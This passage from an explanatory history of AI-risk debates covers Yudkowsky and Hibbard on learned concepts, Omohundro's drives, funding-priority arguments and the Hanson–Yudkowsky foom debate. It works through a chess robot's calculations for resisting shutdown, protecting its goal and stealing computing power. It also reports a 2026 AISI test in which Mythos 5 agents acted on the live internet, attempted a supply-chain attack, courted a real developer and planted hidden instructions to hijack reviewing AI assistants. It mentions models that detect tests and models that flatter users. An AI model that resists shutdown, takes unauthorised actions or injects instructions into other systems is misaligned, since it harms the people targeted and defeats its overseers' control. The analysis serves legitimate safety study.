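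Yudkowsky's blog post *Magical Categories* (2008) gave a mathematical version of this argument. A concept such as "smile" divides all possible pictures into examples and non-examples. In a much smaller case than his, pictures have only two pixels, each black or white. There are 2² = 4 possible pictures, and therefore 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them. If a trainer labels three of the four pictures, two concepts still fit the labels, and they classify the fourth differently. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and the number of concepts is 2 raised to the power of that number. No realistic set of examples could narrow this down to one. Which concept the machine learns depends on its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others, and its trainers may not share that tendency.

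Hibbard replied that people also learn categories from limited examples and mostly agree on them. Hardly anyone, for example, thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people about categories would learn the human consensus. His 2004 design used this idea, with one process learning what happiness is from people's agreement and another learning how to produce it. Yudkowsky thought the machine could misclassify agreement just as it could misclassify happiness. In *Magical Categories* he imagined it mass-producing things that it classed as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

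Hibbard also said that Yudkowsky should attack a careful design if he wanted to show that machines learning from rewards must turn out badly. Such a design could, for example, count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that the machine had no reason to kill unhappy people. It could also average people's happiness, so that the machine gained nothing simply by changing the number of people. Yudkowsky compared these additions to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic* and said he had to move on.

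Hibbard was wrong to allege a contradiction, because a machine can know the difference between two things and value both. But Yudkowsky had shown only that a bad generalisation was possible. A learner won't necessarily pick a strange concept just because a huge number of them fit the data, and children manage to learn what a smile is. Yudkowsky believed that a machine would lack whatever makes children generalise as we do, but nobody could test this in 2006 because no machine was anywhere near intelligent enough.

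### Why a chess robot would fight for its plug

Omohundro asked what would happen if builders correctly gave a robot a goal that sounded harmless, such as playing chess. In a ten-minute talk at the AGI conference in Memphis, he predicted that such a robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) gives a longer version of the argument.

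He borrowed his model from economics. A rational agent has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a set of beliefs about how likely each outcome is. For every action it could take, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

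It then takes the action with the highest total. If the chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, its expected utility is its expected number of wins.

An example with invented numbers shows how the robot would reason. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays switched on, and an operator comes to unplug it. The robot can let this happen or resist. If it resists and loses, the operators scrap it.

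| Situation | Expected wins if it complies | Expected wins if it resists |
|---|---|---|
| The operators will never switch it back on, and resistance has a 10% chance of success | 0 | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 |
| The operators are 95% likely to switch it back on after a repair, and resistance has a 60% chance of success | 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 | 0.60 × 1,000 = 600 |
| The same repair, but resistance has a 99% chance of success | 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 | 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 |

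In the first case, the robot resists because it can't win games while switched off, not because anyone gave it a fear of death. In the second case, it cooperates because fighting carries a 40 per cent chance of getting it scrapped, while complying carries only a 5 per cent chance that it stays off for good. In the third case, it resists because it has become better at fighting, although its goal hasn't changed. Its operators couldn't have predicted this from its good behaviour while it was weak.

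The robot would protect its goal for the same reason. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later version of the argument from Omohundro's company, describes an operator who wants the robot to play checkers too. Suppose the robot would win 1,000 games of chess if left unchanged, or 500 of chess and 500 of checkers if changed. The changed robot would count all 1,000 games as wins, but the robot has to decide before the change, when it counts only chess. It would therefore count 500 fewer wins if changed, so it tries to keep its goal as it is.

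In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of the Memphis talk, Omohundro described three exceptional cases in which a system might change its own utility function. The function might refer to itself in some odd way, so that changing it is the best way to satisfy it. It might take up so much memory that the system deletes parts it doesn't expect to use. Or the system might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking, a case he credited to Shulman. The 2013 version adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products.

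Finally, nearly every goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and usable energy. Suppose the robot would win 1,000 games with the computing power it has, and 1,200 if it stole more. If it steals, there is a 5 per cent chance that its owners catch it and switch it off for good before it wins any. Stealing gives 0.95 × 1,200 = 1,140 expected wins, which is more than 1,000, so it steals. At the Summit, Omohundro pointed out that a chess machine with a long enough time horizon would want to build a spaceship, because most resources are in space.

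The builders can change these results. If they make the robot subtract 500 wins for theft, the total for stealing drops to 640 and the robot doesn't steal the computers. Omohundro always allowed for this, and the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper he presented in Memphis, defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He thought the danger was that builders would not realise they had to counteract anything. They would also have to define accurately what they were forbidding. A robot designed to avoid "theft" under a narrow definition may still take things in a way the definition doesn't cover, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about.

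### Does the robot have to be a perfect maximiser?

Omohundro knew that few AI systems in 2008 worked like his robot, but he argued that self-improvement would push all of them in that direction. His argument concerned the harm that inconsistent preferences do to whoever holds them. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting time and petrol. Other inconsistencies let a bookmaker offer someone a set of bets that they will accept but that together are certain to lose them money. Omohundro called these inconsistencies "vulnerabilities", and relied on a theorem that an agent with none of them must behave as if it maximises expected utility.

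Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that animals encounter. He remembered a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's shiny car bumper for a month, because its ancestors had never encountered bumpers. A self-improving machine would look for its weaknesses in advance and remove them.

Even if this is right, the drives do not follow from it. The theorem requires consistent preferences but puts almost no limit on what they are. A robot that gives its lowest score to any future in which it fights its operators has consistent preferences, and it lets them unplug it. Self-preservation comes from having a goal in the world that the robot can reach only if it keeps running, and from caring about little else.

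Critics objected to the second of these assumptions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research group at Utrecht University, argues that Omohundro wrongly treats goals as always justifying the means. This objection is right about the robot in his example but weakens his general claim less, since he agreed that builders could add other values and said only that these would not appear without effort.

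The argument applies only to systems that understand their own situation and can act in the wider world. An ordinary chess program would not resist being unplugged, because it chooses only among legal chess moves. Omohundro limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, but he told his Memphis audience that these would eventually include all the systems at the conference.

Humans are not perfect maximisers, and Omohundro himself said that the economists' rational agent describes people badly. Yet most people try to stay alive, like having money and would refuse a pill that changed their deepest values. They also accept limits, and many retire with ambitions unfulfilled. So a system doesn't need a precise utility function to show these drives. It needs to plan towards goals over some length of time, understand what could stop it and lack a strong enough reason to hold back. This weaker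 version of the argument predicts only a tendency, whose strength will depend on how people build and train the system, whereas Omohundro often spoke as if the behaviour were certain.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the idea to friends, but that people at his own talks had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. He had expected them to agree that there was a problem and start working on safe designs.

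### Language models know what a smile is

Hibbard's claim that machines could learn the human consensus looks much more plausible now than in 2006. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing. If you ask one whether a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would be a happy place, it will answer no and explain why.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never said a superintelligence would fail to understand us. His message of 12 June 2006 supports them, because in it he accepted that the machine could tell the difference. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, summed up the position in the title of a post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

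Yudkowsky also claimed, in *Magical Categories*, that the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication. No set of labelled examples can fully mark out the boundaries of a category such as "good", so the builders would struggle even to get the idea across. Language models do weaken this claim, because their developers can refer to kindness or honesty in plain English and the model already has a fairly good idea of what they mean. Hibbard's 2001 plan would have taken a simple machine's crude concept of happiness and made it the permanent goal of a much cleverer one. Developers of language models mostly work in the opposite order. The model first learns a great deal about people by predicting text, and then they train it to behave in particular ways.

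*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a post from March 2023, goes further and argues that the way people form their values is not especially complex and works on principles similar to those of current AI training. If that is right, training could give a model decent values as well as knowledge of human values.

So part of the difficulty was always getting a system to act on what it knew, and it still is. Companies now train language models partly on human approval, which is close to what Hibbard proposed in 2004. The models have not gone to the extremes imagined in the early arguments, but they do flatter people. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April 2026 that the amount of flattery depends on how users phrase what they write. AISI's tests have also produced much more worrying evidence.

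### What AI agents did in a British test

AISI tests models' hacking abilities under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, according to its technical paper, as quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

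In the most serious case, Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, decided to complete its exercise with a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other programs rely on. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the volunteer who maintained a project there. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model also planted hidden instructions to hijack any AI assistant that reviewed its code. In another run, a Mythos 5 agent published its login details so that other agents in the same test could use the account, and left them instructions on how to coordinate.

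This looks a lot like Omohundro's drive to acquire resources. Nobody asked the agents to collect accounts or recruit other agents, but they did so because it was useful for the task. Mythos 5 is not a strict utility maximiser, so the incident supports the weaker version of his argument, that a system that plans well enough will tend to pursue whatever helps. The incident is not evidence about self-preservation or goal protection, since a hacking exercise doesn't test whether a model will let people switch it off or retrain it.

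According to Cyber Daily, AISI admitted that it had set up the exercises incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. The testers had also not forbidden the agents to manipulate people, because they thought models with safety training didn't need to be told. It was unclear whether Mythos 5 understood what it was doing. In its recorded reasoning it judged that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have taken the developers for part of the exercise. In a cautious early conclusion quoted by Constellation Research, AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

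*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026), a follow-up, examined why Mythos 5 attempted the attack and drew wider lessons about model behaviour and oversight. The reason matters to the argument between Yudkowsky and Hibbard. If the model misunderstood the situation, that would be fairly reassuring, because testers could fix the problem by giving it better information. If it knew that it was attacking a real person and went ahead anyway, this was a much milder form of the failure Yudkowsky had described, in which a system can recognise harm but does not act on that knowledge. AISI's first analysis found mixed evidence about which explanation was correct.

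Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task that people had given it, so the incident does not show that it had a hidden goal of its own, let alone that it wanted power for its own sake. The incident also does not show that training can't fix the problem. Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to reckless behaviour and biased reasoning. The company could not identify a single cause, but it found that biased reasoning had declined over time across its released models. When AISI set four earlier models to work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, it found no confirmed case of one sabotaging safety research.

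At least two of those four models could tell a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. A commenter on *Magical Categories* raised the same difficulty in 2008, suggesting that a weak AI might avoid doing anything disturbing so that its programmers would believe it had learned the right values. Not every company's models are improving, even in tests. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

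## Why did they rank AI above other causes?

Yudkowsky and his allies had to show that a dollar spent on AI would do more good than a dollar spent on vaccines or nuclear disarmament. The technical case that a carelessly designed AI would be dangerous was not enough, because a danger can be real without being the best use of the next donation. For example, an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the earth about once every hundred million years, so the chance in any one century is about one in a million. Astronomers have already ruled out an imminent impact, at a cost of roughly $100 million.

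### The argument for putting AI first

The argument starts with how much people stand to lose. Bostrom told the 2006 Singularity Summit that a risk has scope (how many people it affects), intensity (how badly it affects each person) and probability, according to IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). He had already argued in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" that the scope of human extinction includes everyone who could ever have lived.

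In that paper he argued that someone who wants there to be as many worthwhile lives as possible should care far more about civilisation's survival than about how soon it settles space. Settling space sooner would help, because the stars are burning through energy that could support people. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could speed up or delay settlement by decades at most. If civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that time, as much as avoiding ten million years of delay.

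In this reasoning, a future person who never exists is a serious loss, but many people think that failing to create someone is nothing like letting someone die. Yudkowsky later told Karnofsky that he did not count the two as equal either, but that the difference was less than a factor of ten. With so many possible future people, a factor of ten hardly changes the result.

The group's next point was that almost nobody was working on the problem. In a conversation written up by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, said that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of it. With so few people working on Friendly AI, a new researcher could pick the most important unsolved question, whereas a new cancer researcher would join many thousands of others. But neglect is ambiguous evidence, since a problem may have no researchers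 because everyone has overlooked it or because the people best placed to judge it think it isn't real.

They also thought early work would help more than later work. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues advised concentrating on work "whose benefits will compound over time". For example, a paper that attracted a few researchers in 2010 could lead to a research field by the time one was needed.

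Finally, success with AI would help with everything else. Yudkowsky and Salamon's paper suggested that a machine smarter than people could help eradicate diseases and prevent nuclear war. In a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom had applied this reasoning to the order of inventions. He argued that a safe superintelligence, if built first, could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. Otherwise, they would have to survive nanotechnology and then face superintelligence as well.

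None of this matters if the chance of an AI catastrophe is close to zero, and in 2008 there was very little evidence about how high it was.

### What a conference in Oxford guessed

In July 2008 Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The programme described in Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* ranged from nuclear terrorism and pandemics to supernovae and climate change. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The question on AI concerned the "total killed by superintelligent AI". The median answers included these:

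| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All causes together | not asked | not asked | 19% |

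AI's rank depends on which column a donor cares about. It is the least likely of the named causes in the first column but ties with nanotechnology weapons for first place in the last. Participants thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas they expected most nuclear wars and pandemics to leave survivors. So the survey supports ranking AI near the top only if extinction is much worse than a disaster that kills a billion people, as "Astronomical Waste" implies it is.

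Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, although some of these may have meant zero, and did not report how many people took part. The respondents had all chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, so they probably worried about them more than their colleagues did. The 5 per cent was a guess by an interested group, but it shows that the people making the argument were not relying on a one-in-a-billion chance.

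### Eight lives for a dollar

In the last talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon made a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the value of work on AI risk. She put the risk from AI at 7 per cent and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion, The New Atlantis reported. She concluded that $100 of funding would save roughly 800 lives, and that half a day of someone's time would save about as many.

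Her figure counted only the roughly 7 billion people then alive, not future generations, but it relied on a very optimistic view of what money could do. A 7 per cent chance of losing 7 billion people is an expected loss of 490 million lives. To save eight of those lives, a dollar has to remove about one part in 61 million of the risk (8 ÷ 490 million). If every dollar did as much, $61 million would make AI completely safe. Later dollars would presumably achieve less, but the rate is still remarkable for a problem nobody knew how to solve.

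Salamon warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much. She also said she had discussed it with many people and that the bargain seemed robust, though the answer would fall perhaps tenfold if AI developed gradually. The reporter from The New Atlantis thought such estimates are always somewhat absurd and this one was especially silly. When a critic revived the figure in 2013, Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, said the estimate was nowhere near that robust. Salamon agreed. She still thought donations did a great deal of good, but less than she had believed in 2009.

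### Changing one number

A calculation from 2011 is easier to check because it includes all its inputs. Two participants in a short rationality workshop drafted it, and it appeared on LessWrong as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. They assumed that AI posed a 10 per cent risk and that 100 good papers on safety would win over the 30 per cent of AI researchers who did not take the subject seriously but could be persuaded. They put the cost of each paper at $100,000, the full cost of a graduate student for a year, for a total of $10 million.

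reduction in risk per dollar = (0.10 × 0.30) ÷ $10,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁹

Multiplying by 7 billion people gives 21 lives per dollar. The post gives "a little over two", which is too low by a factor of ten. Even that figure was high enough to make the author suspicious of the model.

The weak point is the 30 per cent. The formula assumes that persuading 30 per cent of researchers removes 30 per cent of the risk, but the others might build the dangerous machine anyway, and the researchers who were persuaded might not know how to make theirs safe. In a comment on the post, another participant objected to exactly this step and added that the Singularity Institute did not endorse the model. Keeping everything else the same and changing only this input gives very different answers:

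| Effect of the $10 million on AI risk | Lives saved per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 30% of it | 21 | 5 cents |
| Removes 1% | 0.7 | $1.43 |
| Removes 1 part in 1,000 | 0.07 | $14 |
| Removes 1 part in 70,000 | 0.001 | $1,000 |
| Removes 1 part in a million | 0.00007 | $14,000 |
| Adds 1% | −0.7 | the money costs lives |

At the time, $1,000 per life was about what GiveWell hoped to get from a very good health charity. Supporters could fairly say that AI work would save more lives per dollar even if the original input were thousands of times too high. But nobody in 2011 could tell whether a hundred papers would reduce the risk by one part in a thousand or one part in a million. The papers might even increase it, since research on how advanced AI might work could help careless people build it sooner.

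### Was this just Pascal's Mugging?

Some outsiders dismissed the whole argument as a trick in which an enormous payoff makes up for a negligible probability. Yudkowsky had described this trick himself in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, even 3^^^3, which is incomparably smaller, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on) with about 7.6 trillion layers.

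The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an agent that simply maximises expected value would still hand over the five dollars. A common formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits. Its probability is then about 1 in 10³⁰¹, but 3^^^^3 divided by 10³⁰¹ is still practically 3^^^^3, so the expected number of deaths is vast. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. He had no solution, and worried that an AI without human common sense would pay.

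In a comment, Robin Hanson suggested what Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". If one person can decide the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so the probability of being that person should be about 1/N. This cancels out the huge number of people at stake. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people ignore such a situation even when they had good evidence for it.

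Yudkowsky denied that his case for AI work was a Pascal's mugging, and said in 2013 that people working on existential risk should not argue from small probabilities of large impacts. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) also said that the AI risk movement generally considered such arguments shaky and did not depend on them. The probabilities given, 5 per cent in the survey and 7 per cent in Salamon's talk, are higher than those of many risks that people insure against.

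But those are the chances of a disaster, and a donor needs to know the chance of preventing one. On Salamon's own figures, a $100 gift has about a one-in-nine-million chance of preventing extinction. Defenders compare this with voting. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people often vote even though one ballot hardly ever decides an election. The comparison answers the complaint that small probabilities are never worth acting on, but it doesn't show that one in nine million is the right figure. Past elections give some idea of how often a single vote matters, and there was no similar record for research on Friendly AI.

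The objection is stronger against "Astronomical Waste". If all possible future people count, the stakes are so large that even extremely unlikely effects can dominate a decision. In the philosophy paper *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than claiming magic powers.

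### Karnofsky and the three-review restaurant

Karnofsky objected to the estimates themselves in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), and compared them to restaurant ratings. If one restaurant averages 5 stars over three reviews and another averages 4.75 over 200, most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating site he cited adds ten imaginary average reviews of 3.66 to every beer. The same formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

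He wanted donors to treat charities the same way, starting from what good deeds usually achieve and moving away from that only as far as the quality of the evidence justifies. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose past experience suggests that an action's value is around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates the value of a new action at X. The estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Bayes's rule weights each figure by one over its variance:

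adjusted value = (1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1)

The adjusted value is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.001 when X is 1,000, so a more extreme claim is worth less. Karnofsky contrasted this with the common defence that a 99.99 per cent chance of being wrong still leaves an expected value of 0.0001 × X, which grows without limit as X does. He said some people had told him that charities working to prevent extinction must be best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

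Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the charity Giving What We Can, accepted the need to adjust but replied that the bell curve was the wrong starting point for extreme cases. Carl Shulman gave the example of vaccination in poor countries, which saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones. Yet a bell curve gives a charity less than one chance in hundreds of billions of being more than seven standard deviations better than average, so Karnofsky's formula would make people disbelieve some things that are true.

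A distribution that allows for more extreme cases gives a much milder result. Suppose the chance that a charity saves at least X lives per million dollars is (10 ÷ X)^1.5. One charity in a thousand then saves 1,000 lives or more, and one in a million saves 100,000 or more. The second group is a thousand times rarer but does a hundred times as much good, so its rarity outweighs the extra good by only a factor of ten, which fairly ordinary evidence could make up.

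Karnofsky admitted that his model was a simplification, and said in 2013 that it had never ruled out charities working on existential risk. It ruled out giving to one just because the stakes were huge, without strong reasons to think the charity could make a difference. Requiring such reasons is sound whichever curve is right, and neither Salamon's calculation nor the workshop's provided them. GiveWell's verdict on the Singularity Institute rested on more specific criticisms.

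### Could anyone do useful work so early?

Even someone who accepted the numbers could object that it was too soon to work on making AGI safe. Nobody knew what an AGI would look like, so the research might be wasted. Yudkowsky and colleagues agreed that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades, but they thought the failed predictions of the 1950s did not prove that it would never come. Researchers now had much faster hardware, enormous datasets, better learning algorithms and more knowledge of the brain.

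They also listed work that people could start at once. Computer scientists could study programs that rewrite themselves without losing their goals, beginning with the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Others could model how fast AI might advance, improve forecasting, or look for ways to stop countries from racing each other and neglecting safety. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, her other talk at the 2009 Summit, Salamon added research on moral psychology, to find out what people actually value.

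Some of these projects were much more likely to be useful than others. Better forecasting or a plan for avoiding an arms race would help however AI turned out to work, while a proof about Gödel machines would help only if real AI worked in a similar way. The paper also acknowledged that learning how to reduce the risk would become easier as advanced AI came closer, which is a reason for a donor to save the money and give it later.

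### Nanotechnology, pandemics and poverty

Nanotechnology was the closest rival, since the Oxford participants thought its weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction. The main reason to put AI first was Bostrom's point that a safe superintelligence could deal with the risks from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology couldn't deal with the risks from AI. This argument holds only if people can make a superintelligence safe in time. Otherwise, hurrying to build one adds a danger. *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, agreed with Salamon that both technologies deserved far more effort, but argued that she should have counted the welfare of future AIs as well as people's. It also took the institute's talks about bad human decisions as a reason to build AI as fast as possible, since a machine could make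 better decisions without being superintelligent.

Pandemics and nuclear war look more urgent than AI to anyone who gives extinction no special status. Bostrom himself put nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and pandemic disease high among the nearer-term dangers in EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2014), Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that he preferred to think about global catastrophes in general and did not consider a sharp distinction between them and extinction important. Without that distinction, AI ranks much lower on the Oxford figures.

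Poverty was the hardest comparison, because a donor could save someone's life now. Supporters of AI work could respond without counting future generations. Shulman later argued, in *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), that US government agencies already spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, so the death of all Americans would be a loss of $1,300 trillion. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, used a value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, it could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on prevention, depending on how well the spending works.

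Health charities had far better evidence of how well their spending worked, though it was weaker than many donors believed. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky reported serious flaws in a leading set of figures on how much good different kinds of aid do for their cost. Still, aid workers could treat patients and count the results, but no one had measured the cost of preventing an AI catastrophe.

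## Would one AI project suddenly overtake everyone else?

The case for starting on Friendly AI so early relied heavily on foom, the runaway self-improvement that would let one AI overtake everyone else. In that case, its builders would get only one chance to choose its goals well. If instead many firms improved their machines over years and traded with one another, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes.

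Robin Hanson expected AI to come from many firms rather than from one project that suddenly overtook the rest. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008, and the institute later collected their posts in a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. But he thought a single hand-coded AI was very unlikely to go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 per cent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

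### Three speeds of economic growth

Hanson began with economic history. In June 2008, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published his article *Economics Of The Singularity*. It divides the human past into eras in which the economy, or in the earliest era the population, doubled at a fairly steady pace.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up on the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
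| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | "a week to a month" | 60 to 250 times |

Hanson's range in the last row is too fast by his own method. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is about three months. Even if the economy doubled only every three months, it would be sixteen times larger after a year.

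Hanson was less sure when the next jump would come. The three eras so far have lasted about nine, seven and ten doublings, which would make the next jump overdue. Comparing industry with the earlier growth of animal brains, which doubled sixteen times before humans appeared, gives a date around 2075. Hanson said on Overcoming Bias that the magazine had printed a bolder opening than his draft, in which he wrote only that our grandchildren's economy "may" follow such a break. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, Häggström (2013) wrote that, as a statistician, he found the pattern unconvincing because it has so few data points and no mechanism to explain why it should continue.

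Growth could jump suddenly without a "foom", in which one project overtakes everyone else. Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any rival, whereas the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily, so people could watch what their neighbours did and copy it.

### The company that kept its tools to itself

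Hanson opened the November exchange with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement, selling little more than a few minor patents and keeping the best tools for its own toolmakers. When its costs are low enough, it will suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

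The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for thinking, and then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood computers, the most powerful invention of his century, long before most people, and he had a skilled team using its own tools to build better ones. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

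Hanson then listed conditions that make a winner's lead larger or smaller. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. They shrink when rivals can copy each other, share standards or buy parts from one another. After Hanson reworded a sentence about friendliness, Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a condition he called "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought this explained much of why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood it.

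### Copying a brain instead of designing one

Hanson doubted that anyone would design a human-level mind soon. He thought whole brain emulation was the most likely way to get one within a century, because computers and scanners were improving steadily and researchers already had good models of some parts of neurons.

He argued that because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, an invention that replaces human labour can speed up the whole economy much more than one that improves only farming or manufacturing. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Employers could then make trained workers as fast as they needed them, and the workers would get cheaper as computers did.

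If machines took over every task, most people could no longer live on their wages, though anyone who owned a small share of the new economy could live comfortably. Hanson did not expect the machines to exterminate people. Tall and short people live, trade and marry with each other, so they don't go to war, and he hoped that robots well integrated into the economy would live peacefully with humans for the same reason.

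### Yudkowsky's precedents: the first replicator and the human brain

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had chosen the wrong historical comparisons for AI, because farming and industry changed what people did with their brains but not the brains themselves. He preferred to compare AI with the first molecule that copied itself and with the arrival of human minds, both of which led to a takeover of the planet. In a post called "Surprised by Brains", he imagined two observers who have never seen intelligence arguing about whether the new creatures called humans will achieve anything important. The sceptic turns out to be wrong, even though all past experience supports him. Häggström enjoyed the dialogue but worried that it came close to a favourite argument of cranks, that people laughed at Galileo too.

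Human evolution also suggested that intelligence does not become drastically harder to improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) observed that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admitted that this was very oversimplified. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a later version of the argument. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships.

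Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later argued that progress would be gradual, pointed out in reply that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees good at technology, so a simple change could release a lot of unused ability. AI companies are always trying to make their systems useful, and will make easy improvements as soon as they can. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but did not think this showed that progress would be smooth.

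His central argument was that an AI could create a stronger feedback loop than people can, because it could rewrite the program that does the rewriting. People have used science to build computers, but they have never been able to use computers to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. On this view, Engelbart's loop of using tools to invent better tools was too weak, since a mouse makes an engineer a little quicker at a desk but not much better at inventing the next tool.

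Yudkowsky also thought that a few deep insights might separate a program that makes little progress from one that improves rapidly, so a small team could find them first. The AI could then buy or steal time on other people's computers. In one of his scenarios, it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and uses the proteins they send back to build microscopic factories. Hanson replied that twenty insights, each doubling the system's power, would multiply that power by about a million (2²⁰), which he thought would still be far too little to overtake the world.

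### When does each round come faster than the last?

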